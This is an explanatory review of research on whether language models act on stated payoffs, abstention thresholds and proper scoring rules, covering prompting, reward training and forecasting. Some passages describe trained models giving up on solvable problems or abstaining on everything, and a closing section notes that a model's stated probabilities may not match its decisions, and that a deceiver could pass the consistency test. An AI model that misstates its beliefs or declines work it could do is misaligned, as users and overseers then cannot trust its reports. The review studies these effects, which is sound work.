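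GPQA Diamond is a fairer test because most of the models knew many of the answers. Averaged over all penalties, the rule improved scores by 0.02 to 0.16 on GPQA Diamond, compared with 0.11 to 0.29 on Humanity's Last Exam.

Some of the models' failure to abstain may also have come from the prompt's wording. After listing the payoffs, it asked for "your best answer" and a confidence level, so a model that prioritizes direct requests over payoffs would answer every time. In a second version, the researchers told the models to use their confidence to decide and to abstain if they were not confident enough. This barely changed the results, but the second version still asked for a best answer.

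### Changing the wording and the threshold separately

Moon ran a better experiment, which varied the wording and the payoff independently. It tested 12 versions of four small open models: OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B. The three versions of each model were saved at successive stages of the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant.

The basic prompt used the rule from the open-rubric experiment. At the 75% threshold, for example, it told the model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below 75%, and said that abstention would score as 75% correct. Moon then added a single line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." He ran both versions, with and without a threshold, on the same 500 trivia questions. The average abstention rates were:

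| | No scoring rule | 50% threshold | 75% threshold | 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At any threshold, the extra line raised abstention by around 70 percentage points. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 5.5 points without the line and by 0.8 points with it. A model that followed the rule would have abstained at least as often at the higher threshold, unless its beliefs had changed.

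The table also shows how a simpler experiment could mislead. If a researcher had compared only a plain question with a prompt that stated a 90% threshold and named the abstention reply, abstention would have risen from 4% to 92%, and the models would have seemed to take the stakes very seriously. Todasco's betting experiment also compared two conditions, and the role, the answer format and the payoff all differed between them.

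A lack of room for abstention to rise doesn't fully explain these results. Abstention had little room with the extra line, since it was already at 93% with a 50% threshold, but it had plenty of room without the line and still fell. Moon also tested eight other open models, with up to 32 billion parameters. Four of them had room to abstain more, since they abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line, but raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by at most 3.4 points.

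Other changes in wording had much larger effects. Among prompts that implied the same 75% threshold, the 12 versions abstained on 35% of questions when a paraphrase spelled out the points for each outcome, but on only 10% when another paraphrase told them to answer only if they were more than 75% sure. They abstained on 24% when the prompt described the rule as a three-point penalty, and on 9% when it added a request for a short reply to the original rule. The highest rate in this set, 55%, came from a prompt that had no threshold and just told the models to say "I don't know" if they didn't know.

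Moon's extra line both names a way to abstain and limits the form of the reply, and the experiment can't fully separate the two effects. Naming the option probably matters more, because permission to say "I don't know" raised abstention, while asking for a short reply lowered it.

### Checking one question at a time

If a higher threshold made a model decline 50 questions it had previously answered and answer 50 it had previously declined, its average abstention rate would not change. Moon therefore also followed each question across five thresholds, from 50% to 99%.

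A model that thinks its answer is 80% likely to be right should answer when the threshold is 50% or 75% and abstain when it is 90%, 95% or 99%. If it thinks the answer is only 40% likely to be right, it should abstain at all five thresholds. As the threshold rises, the model should switch at most once, from answering to abstaining. A model that abstains on a question at 50% but answers it at 90% can't be applying the rule to a fixed belief.

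This check is useful because it doesn't require us to know what the model believes or whether the belief is accurate, so even a badly overconfident model can pass. Failing is evidence against compliance, but passing doesn't prove compliance, because a model that always abstains can also pass.

Without the extra line, the share of questions that failed the check ranged from 1.4% to 40.1% across versions and averaged 13.5%. Some failures could be noise, and reading a high threshold might itself change a model's confidence in its answer. With the line, the share fell to between 0.2% and 7.6%.

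The second result makes the flat 91% to 93% abstention rate harder to interpret. A model that followed the rule would also abstain at about the same rate at every threshold if it considered nearly all of its answers less than 50% likely to be right. The final version of OLMo 3 could have been such a model. It abstained on 483 of the 500 questions at the 50% threshold, and when forced to answer those questions, it was right on 32% of them. The evidence against compliance is therefore stronger without the line, where abstention moved in the wrong direction and individual decisions contradicted each other.

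The abstention counts are somewhat uncertain because the language model that graded the replies counted vague non-answers as abstentions. Without the extra line, 12.7% of replies abstained openly in their first sentence, and the grader inferred abstention in another 7.7%. For every model family except OLMo 3, nearly all the abstentions were inferred. A second AI grader agreed with the first on 97.5% of a sample, but a simple search for phrases like "I don't know" gave quite different counts.

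### Multiple-choice questions with no right answer

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, found a similar contrast between wording and penalty in commercial models. They took maths questions with ten options and removed the correct one, leaving the model to choose a wrong option or abstain. For each model, they looked at questions it had consistently answered correctly when the right option was present, so a lack of knowledge was unlikely to explain a wrong choice.

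The table gives the percentage of these questions on which each model still chose a wrong option. The prompts for the first three columns of results warned that there might be no valid option. The prompt for the last column gave the payoffs without this warning.

| Model | Warning, penalty of 0.5 | Warning, penalty of 1 | Warning, penalty of 2 | No warning, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.1% | 12.8% | 13.2% | 23.5% |
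| GPT-5-nano | 15.2% | 15.5% | 14.8% | 23.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 27.8% | 27.6% | 26.6% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 46.8% | 45.5% | 46.4% | 75.7% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 10.2% | 9.1% | 9.9% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 13.5% | 13.6% | 12.1% | 21.7% |

Quadrupling the penalty made almost no difference, while removing the warning increased every model's errors by roughly half or more. But the penalty result is weaker evidence than it looks. In the main version of the test, a right answer was worth four points. If that was true throughout, answering was worthwhile above a confidence of only 11%, 20% or 33%, depending on the penalty. Only a model with between 11% and 33% confidence in its choice had a reason to change its decision. A model that had worked out the answer and couldn't find it in the list should have abstained at all three penalties, and one that was mistakenly confident in an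 option should have chosen it at all three.

Kim and Jung also tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, which chose a wrong option on 10% and 19% of these questions, respectively. They tested those models with only one penalty, so the results can't show whether the size of the penalty affects the models' answers.

### A missing probability or an unused one?

A model could ignore a penalty because it has no good estimate of how likely it is to be right, or because it has one but fails to compare it with the threshold. Software can fix the second problem by making the comparison for the model, but it can't supply a good estimate that the model doesn't have.

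Moon tested whether the model could compare a probability with a threshold by giving it both numbers. The prompt contained a question, the model's own answer, the chance that the answer was correct (80%, for example) and the threshold. The model then had to submit the answer or abstain. This should have been easy, since 80% is above a threshold of 50% and below one of 90%.

Moon measured the response on a scale from 0, for a model that ignores the threshold, to 1, for one that follows it exactly. The 12 versions averaged 0.037. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 scored low partly because they gave their own assessment of the answer about as much weight as the probability they were given. OLMo 3 relied almost entirely on the stated probability, but its final version still scored only 0.09.

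When Moon removed the question and answer and left only the numbers, the average rose to 0.18. The Tulu 3 versions scored between 0.30 and 0.51, up from no more than 0.05 with a real question. So some of these models can compare two percentages to some extent, but they mostly stop doing it when there is a concrete answer to give.

Two of the other open models did better with a real question. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31, though each faced only 20 questions. Yet when they had to judge their own confidence instead of being given a probability, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased abstention by only 3.4 points for Qwen3-14B and 2.6 points for Phi-4.

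To test whether the models had usable probabilities, Moon asked each one in a fresh conversation whether its earlier answer was true. He took the probability it assigned to "true" and corrected it using questions with known answers. A program then submitted the answer only if the corrected probability was above the threshold. At the 50% threshold, the program answered 46% of questions, and 71% of those answers were right. At 75% it answered 17% of questions and 82% of the answers were right, and at 90% it answered 4% and 89% were right. When the prompt included the extra line, the models themselves had answered between 7% and 9% of questions at every threshold.

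The models therefore had information about their own accuracy that their decisions didn't use. But the program clearly outscored the models' own decisions only at the 50% threshold, and it depended heavily on the correction. Without the correction, it did worse at the 75% threshold than abstaining on everything. It also did worse when Moon worked out the correction on one set of trivia questions (TriviaQA) and applied it to another about more obscure facts (PopQA). Both explanations seem partly right, since these models make poor use of the probabilities they have and those probabilities aren't very good.

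Moon also tried to teach OLMo 3 to follow the threshold by fine-tuning it on examples of when to answer and when to abstain at thresholds of 50% and 90%. The fine-tuned model behaved erratically at other thresholds. It answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. At 75% it answered 1%, but this rose to more than 93% when Moon added a request to keep the reply to a few words.

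### Models that do respond to the stakes

Moon cites two experiments with larger models that contradict the view that the size of the payoff makes no difference. Wu and colleagues (2025) found that frontier models declined more multiple-choice questions as the penalty for a wrong answer grew, though not in the way that would have earned the most points. The models did better when they made the decision on its own, or in three steps: answer the question, estimate the confidence, and work out the expected score. Kumaran and colleagues (2026) found that large models abstained more as the threshold in their instructions rose, but often far from the right amount. GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when it should have done so only if it was less than 10% sure.

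Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, make the best case for stating payoffs in a prompt. They ask the model for a confidence estimate, tell it the payoffs for answering and abstaining, and add five general principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. In the main version, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.4. If c is the model's probability of being right, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when c − (1 − c) is greater than 0.4, which means when c is above 70%.

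The researchers tested I-CALM on PopQA. With no special instructions, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the questions and got 53% of those answers wrong. With I-CALM, it answered 56% and got 36% of them wrong. To see whether it had abstained on the right questions, the researchers made it guess the answers it had withheld. It had declined 64% of the questions it would have got wrong and answered 81% of those it would have got right. A model that was only more reluctant to answer would not have separated the two groups so well.

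When the researchers removed or changed parts of the prompt, the payoff for abstaining had the largest effect on these decisions. This is evidence that stated payoffs can improve a frozen model's behaviour. Even so, GPT-5 mini was right on only about 64% of the questions it chose to answer, below the 70% threshold. Under the announced payoffs, its answers earned an average of 0.29 points each, less than the 0.4 it would have earned for saying "I don't know". Like the four frontier models, it made better decisions but still answered too often.

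Moon notes that models in the I-CALM experiments reacted far more to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for errors. The arithmetic partly justifies this. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L and abstaining earns r, answering beats abstaining only when confidence exceeds (L + r)/(1 + L). Starting from L = 1 and r = 0.4, increasing the reward by 0.1 raises this threshold from 70% to 75%, while increasing the penalty by the same amount raises it only to 71.4%. A rational model would therefore also react more strongly to the reward. Moon suggests another explanation, that models respond to whether there is a reward for abstaining but respond little to its size.

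Zong and colleagues also found that wording had a large effect. When they told models to say "I don't know" if uncertain, without any payoffs, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70% of the PopQA questions, GPT-5 mini answered 29%, and Llama 3 8B, a small open model, answered 0.2%. Adding payoffs and a confidence estimate may help mainly by preventing this kind of overreaction.

The view that models ignore the size of the penalty is therefore best supported for small open models, and Wang and colleagues' results extend it to several commercial ones, mostly the smaller and cheaper versions. It does not hold for all frontier models, since in some tests how often they abstain changes with the stakes. In the poker experiments, most models also entered fewer hands as the blinds rose. No study has shown a frozen model consistently changing its decisions by the right amount.

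### From factual questions to forecasts

Most of these experiments use trivia, maths or science questions, whose answers already exist. When a model is unsure of a singer's birthplace, the answer is often in its training data. A forecaster, by contrast, may know everything available about an election and still be only 60% sure who will win. Models might handle these two kinds of uncertainty differently, so the results may not apply to forecasting.

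For some forecasts, ignoring the size of the payoff would do no harm. A forecaster can express doubt by reporting 60% instead of abstaining. Multiplying every Brier penalty by ten doesn't change which report is best, so a model should give the same probability whether the stakes are large or small.

The same problem arises when a model has to act on its forecast. Suppose a "Yes" share costs 62 cents and the trading fee is 3 cents. Buying makes sense only if the model thinks the event is more than 65% likely. If the fee rises to 8 cents, the threshold becomes 70%. A model that ignored the change would still buy when its forecast was between 65% and 70%, and those trades would lose money on average even if its probabilities were perfectly calibrated.

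The developer could avoid this by asking the model only for a probability and using ordinary code to decide whether to trade. The code would apply the threshold correctly every time, but its decisions would still depend on how good the probability was. Moon's correction failed when he moved it from one set of trivia questions to another, and a correction based on past football matches could fail in the same way on elections.

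## The case that a reward shifts forecasts only when the model is trained on it

A developer who leaves the final decision to ordinary code still needs a good probability to put into it, and training is one way to get one. According to the third view, a payoff has little effect on a model when a prompt states it, but can change its forecasts substantially when developers use it as a training reward. Only training changes the model's weights, so comparing forecasts before and after training means comparing two different models.

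A small experiment in *Honesty over Accuracy* shows most directly the difference between telling a model about a penalty and training it on one. The researchers first taught Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, to answer multiple-choice medical questions in the right format. The model abstained on 6.6% of the questions when told it would lose 1 point for a wrong answer, and on 5.9% when told it would lose 5. The researchers then trained copies of this model with the penalty as part of the reward. The copy trained with a penalty of 1 abstained on 46% of the questions, and the copy trained with a penalty of 5 abstained on 93%. The prompts stated the penalty both before and after training, so the text alone can't explain the difference.

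### Penalties in the prompt

The same researchers tested stated penalties on 11 models from six companies, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. They used 1,319 school maths problems, 1,273 medical exam questions and 448 graduate-level science questions. A right answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. A control prompt offered the "I don't know" option without mentioning points, which was sensible because Moon's experiments showed that the option alone can make a large difference.

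The models never abstained on the medical questions, although they got between 6% and 36% of the answers wrong. With a penalty of 100, even a model that is wrong 6% of the time loses about 5 points per question. On the maths problems, the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time.

The science questions produced some exceptions. GPT-4o abstained on 5% of them in the control condition and 21% with a penalty of 100, while DeepSeek-V3 went from 2% to 11%. Both still abstained far too rarely, because a model should be more than 99% sure before it risks 100 points, and none of the 11 models got more than about three-quarters of these questions right.

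The researchers call the models "penalty-blind", which is too strong for GPT-4o. The label may also be out of date, because all 11 models are now old and the newer models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as the threshold rose. After the list of points, the prompt included an instruction to provide an answer that maximised expected reward. That could sound like a request to answer, which may have affected the results.

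In one case, DeepSeek-V3 pointed out that a question about two salaries was ambiguous, mentioned the 5-point penalty and wrote that "I don't know" was the safest reply. It then gave a wrong number anyway. The researchers attribute this kind of behaviour to earlier training. If wrong answers carry no penalty in training, as on most benchmarks, thousands of training steps can teach a model to guess habitually. DeepSeek has described a reward of this kind for R1, but the reward used for Gemini 2.5 Pro is undocumented, so outsiders can't check the explanation for every model.

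### The same penalties as a reward

To fix this, the researchers reward the model with the same points during training, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. An answer that the grading program can't parse loses one and a half times as many points as a wrong one, so the model can't avoid the penalty by writing nonsense.

They first tried this on logic puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The model has to work out from the islanders' statements who is which. They trained six copies of Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 puzzles, one for each penalty of 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20. The prompt told the model to say "I don't know" if it wasn't confident but didn't mention the penalty, so the copies could learn about it only from the rewards.

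With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of 1, it abstained on roughly 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones, and its errors fell to below 2% according to one figure in the paper, or to 3% or 4% judging by others. About a quarter of the way through training, the copy with a penalty of 10 abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles. By the end it was answering about 90% of them, so it had not simply forgotten how to solve puzzles, but it still abstained on nearly all of the harder ones.

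However, training a model on a penalty doesn't guarantee that it learns the best response to that penalty. The researchers report that the copy trained with a penalty of 20 ended up abstaining on every puzzle, which scores zero. Under that same penalty, the copy trained with a penalty of 10 averaged 0.56 points per puzzle, so the first copy had learned to give up points it could have earned.

The effect was gentler on competition maths problems, where the researchers trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B. The table shows its results on 2,538 problems that it hadn't trained on:

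| Penalty in training | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Accuracy when it answered | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% | 0% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% | 50% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% | 67% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% | 83% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 91% |

The first penalty point bought the most. It nearly halved the errors and cost less than one percentage point of right answers. To check whether the model was declining the right problems, the researchers gave the 154 problems that the penalty-1 copy usually declined to the copy trained without a penalty. That copy got only 34% of them right, compared with 88.5% overall. (The researchers used the same 2,538 problems to decide which saved version of each model to report, so the figures are probably a little flattering.)

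Besides changing when the models were willing to commit to an answer, training changed how long they kept trying. On one puzzle, the copy trained without a penalty found the solution every time, while the copy trained with a penalty of 10 gave up on 72% of its attempts, sometimes after following much of the same reasoning. Its "I don't know" was sincere in that it hadn't reached an answer, but it had stopped looking because of what it had learned from the reward.

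### One model for every penalty

Training a new model whenever the penalty for an error changed would be inconvenient, so the researchers tried to teach a single model to use the penalty stated in the prompt. For each training problem, they picked a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 at random, stated it and applied it. The model learned to abstain more when the stated penalty was higher, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points across the separately trained copies.

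A model trained with a varying penalty can collect most of the available reward without using the stated penalty. If it ignores the penalty, its expected reward is the same as if every problem carried the average penalty of 3.6, so it can settle on one level of caution that suits that average. A model that the researchers trained on a fixed penalty of 3.6 did slightly better than the one trained with the varying penalty. The models had learned from the rewards how cautious to be, but not how to work out the right amount of caution from a stated payoff.

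Another option is to train the model to state its confidence and let a program apply the threshold. Damani and colleagues do this with a reward that combines correctness with a Brier penalty on the stated confidence. If the stated confidence were perfectly calibrated, one such model could replace the whole family, since only the threshold would need to change.

In the researchers' comparison on the maths problems, the model did about as well as the specialised copies when the penalty for an error was 0 or 1 point. With a penalty of 10, it averaged 0.19 points less per problem than they did, because it abstained on 55% of the problems. Its confidence figures were too coarse for choosing when to abstain. Raising the threshold from 67% to 83% changed almost none of its decisions, but raising it from 83% to 91% removed almost half of its answers, so a large share of those figures must have fallen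 in that narrow band. The researchers compared their own method with a rival they had trained, so the size of the gap deserves some caution.

Probabilities are harder to avoid in forecasting. A user who asks about an election usually wants to know whether the chance is 55% or 80%, so "I don't know" is a poor answer.

### Training on the outcomes of real events

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) was an early test of using outcome rewards to train a forecaster. The researchers started with a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 and 10,000 resolved Polymarket questions, each with news headlines from before the forecast date. The model wrote out its reasoning and gave a probability, and its reward was the negative of the Brier score. It saw each question once, in chronological order. When the researchers let a model see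 questions again, it started to memorise the outcomes. In a second round, they added 100,000 software-generated questions.

When the model failed to give a usable probability in training, its answer received a loss of 1.0, as bad as the worst possible forecast, so almost any number scored better than none. In the final evaluation, such an answer received a loss of 0.25, the same as a forecast of 50%. If the loss in training had also been 0.25, an overconfident model could have improved its score by giving unusable answers to hard questions.

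The choice of algorithm mattered as much as the scoring rule. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each forecast's reward, then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This puts easy and hard questions on the same scale, but it can also remove the incentive for honest forecasts that a proper score provides. Suppose an event has a 90% chance and the model produces two forecasts, one of 90% and one of 100%. If the event happens, the 100% forecast scores 0.01 higher. If it doesn't, the 90% forecast scores 0.19 higher. The 90% forecast does better on average, since 0.1 × 0.19 is more than 0.9 × 0.01. But in a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation turns the higher reward into +1 and the lower into −1, whatever the margin. The 100% forecast gets the +1 nine times out of ten, so training pushes the model towards certainty.

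Turtel and colleagues saw this in practice. With standard GRPO, 39% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share fell to 8%, but the model sometimes drifted into Chinese or gibberish in the middle of its reasoning. The researchers had to add separate penalties to keep it readable, so the Brier score was no longer the whole reward.

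On 1,265 later questions, the best version had a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the original model and 0.202 for OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time. Its calibration error fell from 0.089 to 0.062. But the 0.190 came from combining seven forecasts per question, which usually improves the score regardless of training. Polymarket's prices scored much better, at 0.151.

### Five proper rules and five different forecasters

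These results show that training on outcomes can improve a forecaster, but not whether the exact payoff rule matters. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* tests that most carefully. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, five times with the same questions, settings and number of steps, changing only the rule that turned a forecast into a reward. Each run produced a different model by training a small set of weights added to the original.

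A proper scoring rule can be thought of as a collection of yes-or-no decisions with thresholds from 0% to 100%. The rule penalizes the forecaster for each decision the forecast gets wrong, and rules differ in how much weight they give each threshold. The Brier score weights them all equally, while the logarithmic score gives much more weight to those near 0% and 100%. Beta(2,8) concentrates on low probabilities and Beta(8,8) on those around 50%. The fifth rule, the spherical score, divides the probability given to what happened by √(p² + (1 − p)²). All five are strictly proper.

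The questions came from news events between July 2024 and January 2026, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a ceasefire by a given date. The model received summaries of articles published before the forecast date. There were 7,076 questions for training and 965 for testing. For each training question, the model produced eight forecasts and the algorithm compared them with each other, without dividing by the standard deviation. The test prompt was the same for every model and asked for a well-calibrated forecast. On the test questions, each model made five forecasts per question:

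| Training reward | Brier score | Calibration error | Average answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.1861 | 0.1099 | 663 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.0568 | 1,089 |
| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | 0.0434 | 454 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.0449 | 790 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.0538 | 363 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.0954 | 2,692 |

Every trained model had a significantly better Brier score than the original, although the result for Beta(8,8) was weaker than the others. The model trained on Beta(8,8) also had almost as high a calibration error as before. That makes sense for these questions, because only 28.5% of the test events happened and many good forecasts were low. If an event's true chance is 15%, Beta(8,8) penalizes a report of 2% less than a hundredth as much as the Brier score does, so it gave the model little incentive to report 15% instead.

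The differences between the other four rules are less certain, because the main comparison has only one training run per rule, and two runs with the same rule can differ by chance. To see how much, the researchers repeated the Brier and logarithmic runs three times each. The average Brier score was 0.1651 for the logarithmic runs (range 0.1638 to 0.1670) and 0.1662 for the Brier runs (range 0.1635 to 0.1682), which reverses their order in the main comparison. These results don't show which of the two rewards makes a more accurate forecaster. The logarithmic reward does seem to produce better calibration, with an average error of 0.043 compared with 0.066, though one of its three runs was no better than the Brier runs.

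Three of the five authors work for Lightning Rod Labs, whose proprietary software generated the questions. The company also took part in the 2025 study, and it has an obvious interest in showing that training on such questions works. This is a reason to want an independent replication of the overall improvement, but it is less of a concern for the comparison between rules, because the company has no clear reason to prefer one rule over another.

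### How equally honest rules teach different things

A perfectly rational forecaster would give the same probability under all five rules, and so would a frozen model that read the rule in its prompt and followed it correctly. If the trained models differ for reasons other than chance, the cause must be how training uses the scores, because all five rules give the same incentive to be honest.

Suppose the model makes three forecasts for one question, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5, and the event then happens. Under the Brier reward they score −0.9025, −0.64 and −0.25, with an average of −0.5975. The forecast of 0.2 is about 0.04 below average, so the algorithm makes the reasoning that led to it slightly less likely. Under the logarithmic reward the scores are −3.00, −1.61 and −0.69, with an average of −1.77. The forecast of 0.2 is now 0.16 above average, so the algorithm makes the same reasoning more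 likely. This happens because the forecast of 0.05 scores so low under the logarithmic reward that it brings the average below the score for 0.2.

The table gives the difference from the group average for both possible outcomes:

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, event doesn't happen | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.31 | +0.10 | −1.23 | +0.27 |
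| 0.2 | −0.04 | +0.06 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| 0.5 | +0.35 | −0.15 | +1.07 | −0.37 |

If the true chance is 20%, the forecast of 0.2 gets the biggest average push under both rules, as it should with a proper score. But the forecast of 0.05 gets a small positive push under the Brier reward (+0.015) and a negative one under the logarithmic reward (−0.03). With unlimited training, both models should end up forecasting 0.2, but after 200 steps their forecasts may differ.

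Reward differences are also several times larger under the logarithmic rule, so a single surprising event moves the model trained on it further at the same learning rate. The researchers limited this by treating any forecast below 0.1% as 0.1%, so no valid forecast could score worse than about −6.9. They gave unusable answers −8 under this rule and −1 under the Brier rule. They also used the same learning rate for all five rewards, so some of the differences between the models could come from that rate suiting some rules better than others.

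### New information or better-adjusted probabilities?

The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to separate likely events from unlikely ones, so a lower score doesn't show which has improved. Better calibration is useful, but a simple method of adjusting the model's forecasts afterward could provide much of it.

We can put a rough lower limit on how much correcting the forecasts would have helped without any training. If the forecasts in one bin are 10 points too high on average, lowering them all by 10 points improves their Brier score by 0.1², or 0.01. The original GPT-OSS-120B had an average gap of 11 points, so correcting each bin would have improved its score by at least 0.11², or 0.012. Training with the Brier reward improved it by 0.021. Someone who already knew the right correction for these questions could therefore have achieved more than half of that gain without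 changing the model's weights. A correction worked out on other questions would do somewhat worse, as Moon found with trivia.

The trained models also got a little better at separating events that happened from those that didn't. When one question resolved yes and another resolved no, the original model gave the first a higher probability about 72.5% of the time. Both the Brier and logarithmic models averaged 74% over the three repeated runs. A correction that keeps the forecasts in the same order can't produce this improvement.

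The researchers used a statistical model to divide the gains into less bias (probabilities that are too high or too low overall), less noise (random variation between forecasts) and more information about the outcome. Less bias contributed the most for all five rewards. Information accounted for over a third of the estimated gain for the model trained on the Brier reward, but only about an eighth for the model trained on the logarithmic reward, where noise reduction was more important. The repeated runs showed the same contrast, but it depends on the statistical model's assumptions. It is also a little puzzling that the two trained models were equally good at ranking likely events above unlikely ones.

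Xu and colleagues make a similar point about the whole field. They cite a separate calibration program that outperformed models specially trained for forecasting, and argue that studies should compare the two using the same data and computing budget. Otherwise, researchers may credit training with fixing a distortion that a tool needing much less computing could have fixed.

The evidence for the third view also has a gap. In the experiment with five rules, the researchers did not test how the untrained model responded to a description of each rule. Reinforced Hesitation compares prompting with training for abstention, and training had by far the larger effect. For probability forecasts, the results show that training works, but not that a prompt would have failed. The "only" in the third view is also hard to reconcile with GPT-4o's response to the science questions, and with the frozen models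 in I-CALM that made better decisions when the prompt included payoffs.

### Rewards from outcomes or from market prices

Outcomes arrive slowly and depend heavily on luck. Suppose an event has a 20% chance and the algorithm compares a forecast of 20% with one of 30%. Under the Brier reward, the 20% forecast scores 0.05 higher if the event doesn't happen and 0.15 lower if it does. Its average advantage is 0.8 × 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.01, but the standard deviation is 0.08. The algorithm would need about 250 such questions for the average advantage to be twice its standard error.

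Scoring forecasts against a market price can remove the luck, and the developer doesn't have to wait for the event. If the price is also 20 cents and the penalty is the squared distance from the price, the better forecast scores exactly 0.01 better every time. But the price may be wrong. If it is 30 cents, training will teach the model to say 30%, and more questions with the same error won't correct it. Xu and colleagues describe the choice as one between variance and bias, and note that prices can reflect thin trading, herding and traders' mistakes.

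Levy tested the effect of luck with school maths problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. He rewarded one small model for getting close to the right answer. For a second model, he treated the answer as a percentage chance and drew the target at random, so a problem with the answer 30 had a target of 100 with a 30% chance and 0 otherwise. He rewarded a third model only for using the right format. After 512 problems, the model with true targets gave the right answer 75% of the time, and the model rewarded only for format did so just under 68% of the time. The model with random targets was right about 65% of the time, so it had learned nothing useful from the random outcomes by then.

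He found something similar with real events. When he trained models on resolved questions and let them look up old versions of Wikipedia articles, they ended up answering 50% to everything. The models improved quickly when he instead used Polymarket prices for 512 heavily traded questions. Even the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, ended up with forecasts closer to the market prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

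The models had been trained to imitate the market price, and Levy also scored them against it. Claude hadn't had that training, so the test doesn't show that the models had become better at predicting the events themselves. In a later note, Levy reports that a few of the news summaries contained the price or something close to it, but too few to explain the gap with Claude.

The note also weakens his case against outcomes. His training divided by the standard deviation of the rewards, a step that Turtel and colleagues had to remove, and he regrets not removing it too. It isn't obvious why that step would lead a model to answer 50% to everything, but the comparison between the two kinds of reward wasn't fair. The experiments with GPT-OSS-120B used outcomes alone, with thousands of questions and without the division, and all five rewards improved the model.

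Prices make the most sense as a training target while a model is still much worse than the market, as the 14-billion-parameter forecaster was. A model that learned to match prices perfectly would never disagree with the market, so it could not find a contract worth buying. To learn where the price is wrong, it has to be trained on outcomes, with enough questions for luck to average out.

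## Does a model's bet express the same belief as its stated probability?

A forecaster that disagrees with the market has to turn its disagreement into a bet. If a model states a probability of 70% and then bets like someone who believes 70%, a betting payoff can help uncover its belief. If the bet fits a different probability, the payoff may have led the model to a new answer, or the stated probability may never have guided its decisions.

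### Two tests of a stated probability

Yamin and colleagues ask a model for a probability and a decision in separate conversations, then apply two tests that don't require knowing the model's preferences or whether its probabilities are accurate.

The first test is whether a model's decisions reveal anything about the outcome that its stated probability leaves out. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, and 30 of them have it. The model diagnoses the disease in 20 patients and declares the other 80 healthy. If 30% sums up everything it knows, its choice of those 20 is arbitrary, and about six of them should be ill. Suppose instead that 14 are ill, which is 70% of the diagnosed patients, compared with 20% of the rest. With only the stated probability to go on, the best forecast is 30% for everyone, which gives a Brier score of 0.21. Someone who also knows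 the decisions can forecast 70% for the diagnosed patients and 20% for the rest, which gives 0.17. The decisions cut the error by 19%, so the model used information that its stated probability didn't express.

The other test checks whether decisions shift steadily as the stated probability rises. Suppose we sort the cases into five groups, from the lowest stated probability to the highest. A model would pass if it diagnosed illness in 5%, 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% of the cases in each group, respectively. If the second and third figures were swapped, it would fail, because it would diagnose illness less often in the third group despite stating a higher probability. The real models could also defer, and the researchers don't know what value each model's decisions place on deferring. They therefore fail a model only if no way of valuing the three options would produce a steady rise.

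A model that chose its probabilities and decisions at random would pass the first test, since its decisions would reveal nothing, so the second test is needed. Yamin and colleagues prove that a model that passes both behaves just like some decision-maker who believes the stated probability and favours the better option, but chooses with some randomness. This doesn't prove that the model holds the belief, and a sufficiently skilled deceiver could also pass.

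Failing the first test doesn't prove that a model is hiding something either. A model might diagnose elderly patients more readily because it treats a missed case as more harmful at that age. If elderly patients given a 30% chance of illness are ill more often than younger ones given the same chance, the model's decisions will help predict who is ill, even after accounting for its stated probabilities. Yamin and colleagues accept that their method can't distinguish such a preference from a belief.

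### Results on four medical tasks

The researchers tested GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on 200 cases from each of four tasks: heart disease, colic in crying infants, childhood fever and diabetes. They asked about each case five times. The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer, and the prompt mentioned no payoff.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test. The table shows how much the error fell when a statistical program that predicted the outcome from the stated probability also learned the decision:

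| Model | Heart disease | Infant crying | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.9% | 6.9% | 1.9% | 0.9% | 4.9% |
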